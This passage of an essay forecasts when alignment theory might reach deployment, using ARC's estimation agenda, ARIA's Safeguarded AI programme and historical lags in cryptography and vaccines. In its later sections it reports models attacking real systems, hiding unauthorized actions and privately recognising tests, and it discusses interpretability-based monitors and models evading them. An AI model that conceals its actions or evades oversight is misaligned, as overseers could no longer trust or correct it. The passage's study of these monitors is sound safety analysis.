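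Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample after ARC had worked on the conjecture for about six months. It disproves a closely related version of the conjecture and makes the main version very likely false. ARC confirmed the counterexample in Lean, software that checks proofs line by line. Even if the conjecture had held, a finite total squared error would have been an imperfect test, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample points evenly instead of choosing them at random, often achieve one without being mechanistic.

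Dalenius's privacy goal failed in a similar way, but the proof against it came 29 years later, whereas ARC lost about six months and one person-year of work to its wrong turn. Hilton and colleagues regard the result as only a small setback for the matching sampling principle, which the counterexample does not refute. They may be right, but the principle is also hard to refute because it relies on an undefined word.

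The choice of construction date is just as doubtful. In May 2026 ARC published a method that estimates the average output of wide multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, without running the network. It is more accurate than sampling, but it applies to networks with random weights, before any training. Such networks do nothing useful, so nobody needs to know whether they are safe. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the method to part of the first step in a proof by induction, and expects the next step, extending it to trained networks, to be much more difficult.

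Winer writes that ARC also needs a way to handle realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask ChatGPT, which no simple formula describes. Winer also lists the need for a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs as good or bad. The function could be far too slow to run, but somebody would still have to define it. In the meantime, Neyman and colleagues suggest using a group of AI systems to judge whether an output is catastrophic. That would give ARC a quantity to estimate, but any guarantee would depend on those systems' judgments.

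### ARIA is paying people to write the definitions

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. In the approach its theorists are developing, people or AI systems write a mathematical model of the part of the world where a controller will operate, and a specification of what the controller must and must not do. An AI system then produces a proof certificate, an argument that a computer can check quickly, showing that the controller meets the specification in that model.

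The programme's theory teams' job is to define the languages in which people will write all of this. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, their intended output is a single dissertation-length definition. Some of the projects have closed and others are active.

Safeguarded AI already has its correct definition for some systems but not for others. "The design meets its specification" has had a precise meaning for microchips for decades, and the remaining difficulty is producing proofs without too much effort. For an AI system that advises millions of people, there is no agreed specification of harm, and nobody has a model of the world detailed enough to prove much about the system. A certificate would guarantee good behaviour only within the model. Some critics doubt that the required formalisation is possible, and others think that even if it is, the work would finish too late to matter.

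ARIA's recent decisions fit this division. It had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning capabilities the programme needed, but dropped the plan in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. The programme's leaders already thought they would probably not choose a winner. They had seen software skills improve across the last four or five leading models, and ARIA (2025) said it now expected many of the capabilities to "come online soon by default".

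The decision also follows from ARIA's own rules. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* states that an ARIA programme should pursue something that is unlikely to happen without the agency's help. ARIA expanded the work on languages and tools instead. It has since said that the programme will move towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, where engineers can often write down what a system should do. A first product in these fields would be valuable, but it would provide little evidence of how long the method will take to reach AI systems that act in the wider world.

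### A forecast for a theory that is still unused

A theory's age should affect its forecast, because each year without deployment removes some of the ways it could have succeeded. Let *p* be the share of similar theories that people eventually deploy, and let *G*(*x*) be the share of those successes that take *x* years or less. If a theory is unused after *t* years, its chance of deployment within the next *h* years is

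*p*[*G*(*t* + *h*) − *G*(*t*)] ÷ [1 − *pG*(*t*)]

The numerator is the share of all similar theories that are first used between year *t* and year *t* + *h*, and the denominator is the share still unused at year *t*. In the earlier example of 100 theories, the formula again gives a theory unused after 20 years a 25% chance of being used in the next 10.

To apply this to ARC, we need a curve for *G*. A simple choice is to assume that each eventual success has the same chance of arriving in every year that it has not yet arrived. If *m* is the median lag, then

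*G*(*x*) = 1 − 2^(−*x*/*m*)

The table below uses the median lags of the four deployed theories to forecast whether ARC's agenda will have a first product by the end of 2036. The forecasts rest on the generous assumption that each disputed start date is valid.

| Dating rule | Start for ARC | Years unused | Median lag | Chance if *p* is 50% | Chance if *p* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First idea to first product | 2022 | 4 | 28.5 | 10% | 2% |
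| Definition to first product | 2025 | 1 | 26.5 | 11% | 2% |
| Construction to first product | 2026 | 0 | 11 | 23% | 5% |

Measuring the lag from the construction instead of the first idea more than doubles the forecast. Changing *p*, the probability of success, has a larger effect, and the four theories can't be used to estimate it because all of them succeeded. If forecasters guess *p*, their forecast mostly reflects that guess, even if they argue at length about the lag.

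The first two rows agree closely, but mostly by coincidence. The median lag from the definition is long because two of the four theories used definitions that were already old. ARC is writing its own definition, as researchers did for web encryption and differential privacy. Using the median lag for those two theories, 7.5 years, would raise the second row's forecast from 11% to 29% if *p* is 50%. Two cases are very little evidence for a forecast, but the other two are hardly relevant.

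Using the same *p* in every row is also unrealistic, because a theory that has produced a working method has already passed several points where it could have failed. Of the 101 promising medical papers, 5% led to a licensed treatment, but the share was 26% among those followed by a favourable trial. If *p* were 5% in the first row and 26% in the last, the forecasts would be 1% and 12%. Success rates for alignment theory may be different, but they should also rise as the work advances.

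### Three ways to get the forecast wrong

The 23% in the table is not justified for ARC's agenda. It uses a lag measured from an efficient construction, but ARC's theory lacks an agreed definition, and the method used to justify applying that lag works only for untrained networks. This is like measuring from Ajtai's 1996 proof for lattice encryption and expecting the short lag that followed the 2010 ring version.

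A forecaster could fix this by adding the wait for a definition and a method that works on trained networks. If that took five years, only five of the ten years would remain for deployment, and the chance of meeting the deadline would fall from 23% to 14%. With an eight-year wait the chance would be 6%, and with a wait of ten years or more it would be zero. The length of the wait is a guess, but leaving it out assumes it is zero. The row that starts from the first idea already includes such a wait, so adding another there would count those years twice.

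Choosing too late an end date causes the opposite error. The median lag to default use is 42 years from the first idea and 19 from the construction, and using these lags lowers the forecasts from 10% to 7% and from 23% to 15%. Default use came late for web encryption because millions of website owners each had to act. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and if they adopted a method, nearly everyone who used their models would benefit. The closest precedent is lattice-based key exchange, which went from a first product to half of traffic in three years.

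Adoption by a few developers is enough only if the danger comes from their models. If any company that can afford a large model could cause a catastrophe, the end event would have to be something like universal use, as it is for security engineers who worry about any remaining unencrypted connection. The forecaster therefore has to decide which danger the theory is supposed to prevent before choosing the end event. Nominal deployment would not help in either case, because a developer could advertise a failure estimate based on ARC's theory while accepting a failure rate too high to protect anyone.

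### AI shortens some stages much more than others

All the lags used so far come from a time when people did the mathematics. AI systems now prove and formalise difficult results in days or weeks, so the time from a precise question to its answer should be much shorter for a theory that starts today. The counterexample to ARC's conjecture is direct evidence of this in alignment theory.

It is less clear that AI shortens the search for the right question. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in a language model, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip and used the test results to improve the method. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers,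 who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas did not improve the results.

The agents could work this way because public tests already existed for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly for that reason, and contrast them with problems where people cannot easily tell whether a solution works. Their examples of such problems include getting a model to reveal what it knows, a problem that ARC posed in 2021 and that helped motivate its current agenda. A public test can still rest on a wrong definition. Agrawal and Srikant's measure of privacy gave a clear score but missed what an attacker could infer.

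Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it covers all kinds of AI research, most of which has little to do with alignment theory. Still, the estimate suggests that forecasters should not assume today's speed will hold for ten years.

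How much a speed-up shortens the total lag depends on how long the accelerated stage would otherwise have taken. Differential privacy took 31 years to reach a first product, and 29 of those came before the definition. Making everything after the definition ten times as fast would have reduced the total only to 29.2 years, while doubling the speed of the search for a definition would have reduced it to 16.5. For LDPC codes, a tenfold speed-up after Gallager's thesis would have cut the lag from 45 years to 4.5, provided somebody had asked an AI system to look at the codes during the decades when coding theorists ignored them.

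AI may also help researchers find good definitions by quickly ruling out bad ones, but only after somebody has made them precise enough to test. This could make the search much faster if researchers have many candidates, and would help less if they have only a vague idea. David Demitri Africa's prediction that AI would speed up well-specified work far more than the search for precise questions still looks reasonable.

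ARC has already changed its plans on this basis. Hilton and colleagues say that spending a year on the conjecture was a strategic mistake even given what they knew at the time, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a problem. ARC now puts more effort into concepts, writing and research infrastructure, so that more capable AI systems will have something useful to work on.

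This is the strongest recent case for starting with theory. The argument is that because AI will do most of the technical work, people should concentrate on the part AI is worst at. It also gives practical support to the earlier argument that an unfinished agenda can be useful when AI takes over the work. Its weak point is the assumption that people will remain better at conceptual work for long enough to matter. If AI systems become good at that too, the human head start may save only a few months, though that could still be worthwhile near a deadline. If they don't, ARC will be able to answer questions very quickly but won't have a reliable way to know whether they are the right questions.

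Urgency and central control seem to matter more than research speed in the standards and adoption stages. An AI system can draft a specification in an afternoon, but the companies affected still have to agree to it. American banks, for example, objected to TLS 1.3 for reasons unrelated to drafting skill.

### What 17 months leaves out

COVID-19 vaccines are the usual example of pressure shortening a long lag. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* asks why a vaccine might take 17 months instead of the 17 years often quoted for medicine. A 17-month count can only start around the beginning of the pandemic. If it starts in January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genome, it ends in June 2021, six months after Britain began vaccinating the public.

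The vaccine Britain used first was based on messenger RNA, which instructs the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. The technology behind it was much older than the pandemic:

| Start | Date | Time to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers inject mice with messenger RNA, and the animals' cells make the protein it encodes | 1990 | 30 years |
| Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman publish a chemical change that makes messenger RNA provoke much less inflammation | 2005 | 15 years |
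| Scientists publish the genome of the virus | January 2020 | 11 months |

The 1990 experiment is roughly a first idea, and the 2005 paper removed one of the main obstacles to an efficient construction. The last row measures how long it took to apply an existing method to a new virus, which is closer to Chrome's replacement of one key exchange with another than to the invention of public-key encryption. Using that lag to forecast ARC's agenda would repeat the error of counting from a construction that doesn't exist yet.

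The vaccine comparison is more useful for the later stages. Governments paid manufacturers to produce doses before the trials had finished, and regulators reviewed results as they arrived. A similar emergency could persuade AI companies to install a new safety method within months. The vaccine trials could be quick because the virus was so common that many volunteers soon caught it, which showed whether the vaccine worked. A method for preventing a rare catastrophe can't be tested this way, because nobody can wait for enough catastrophes to compare two groups of models. That is a large part of the reason for wanting a theory.

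### Partial results can arrive before the theory

In interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, a useful tool can reach practice while the theory people hoped for remains unfinished. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

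Anthropic made this change partly because the most common way to monitor a model, reading its outputs and written reasoning, may be getting less reliable. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.2 model was much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out the steps. Anthropic has also had to investigate cases in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide unauthorized actions, and such investigations often depend on knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time.

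Researchers have struggled to explain fully how models work, but they have had more success translating models' internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, which uses two language models. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the model under study into a written description, and the second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery, so the description has to carry information about the numbers.

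Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Lindsey reports that by December Anthropic was using tools that translate internal activity into text as the basis for production monitors, though they were not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

Tools of this kind therefore went from a published method to production in under seven months, if the count starts with the May 2026 paper. The audit of Opus 4.6 came before that paper, so counting an internal audit as the first product gives a negative lag. If the count starts with the original goal of a full explanation, nothing has been deployed and the case is still censored. Both the short lag and the lack of any deployment are accurate descriptions, so someone who wants to show that alignment research moves quickly, or slowly,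 can choose the one that fits.

The shorter count has the same problem as using AES to date the theory of pseudorandom functions. The translation method learns to describe a model's internal activity without breaking the model into parts or explaining how they interact. It may owe much to years of interpretability research, but using it does not deploy the complete theory. Its success could even make that theory less likely to be developed, because two of the leading teams have moved people to more immediate work. More convenient methods similarly slowed the adoption of McEliece encryption.

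The method also lacks a definition of what it should guarantee. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful to what the model is doing. They checked their findings with other techniques and found that the descriptions became more informative as training continued. This is good evidence that the tool is useful, but it doesn't rule out a description that helps the second model recover the numbers while misleading a human reader.

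RSA also came before its definition, and Anthropic's monitors may prevent real harm for years without a theory behind them. A forecaster who needs only some protection by a given date can count those monitors now. One who needs a guarantee against a model trying to evade the monitor has to keep waiting, and the lag to that guarantee may not have started yet.
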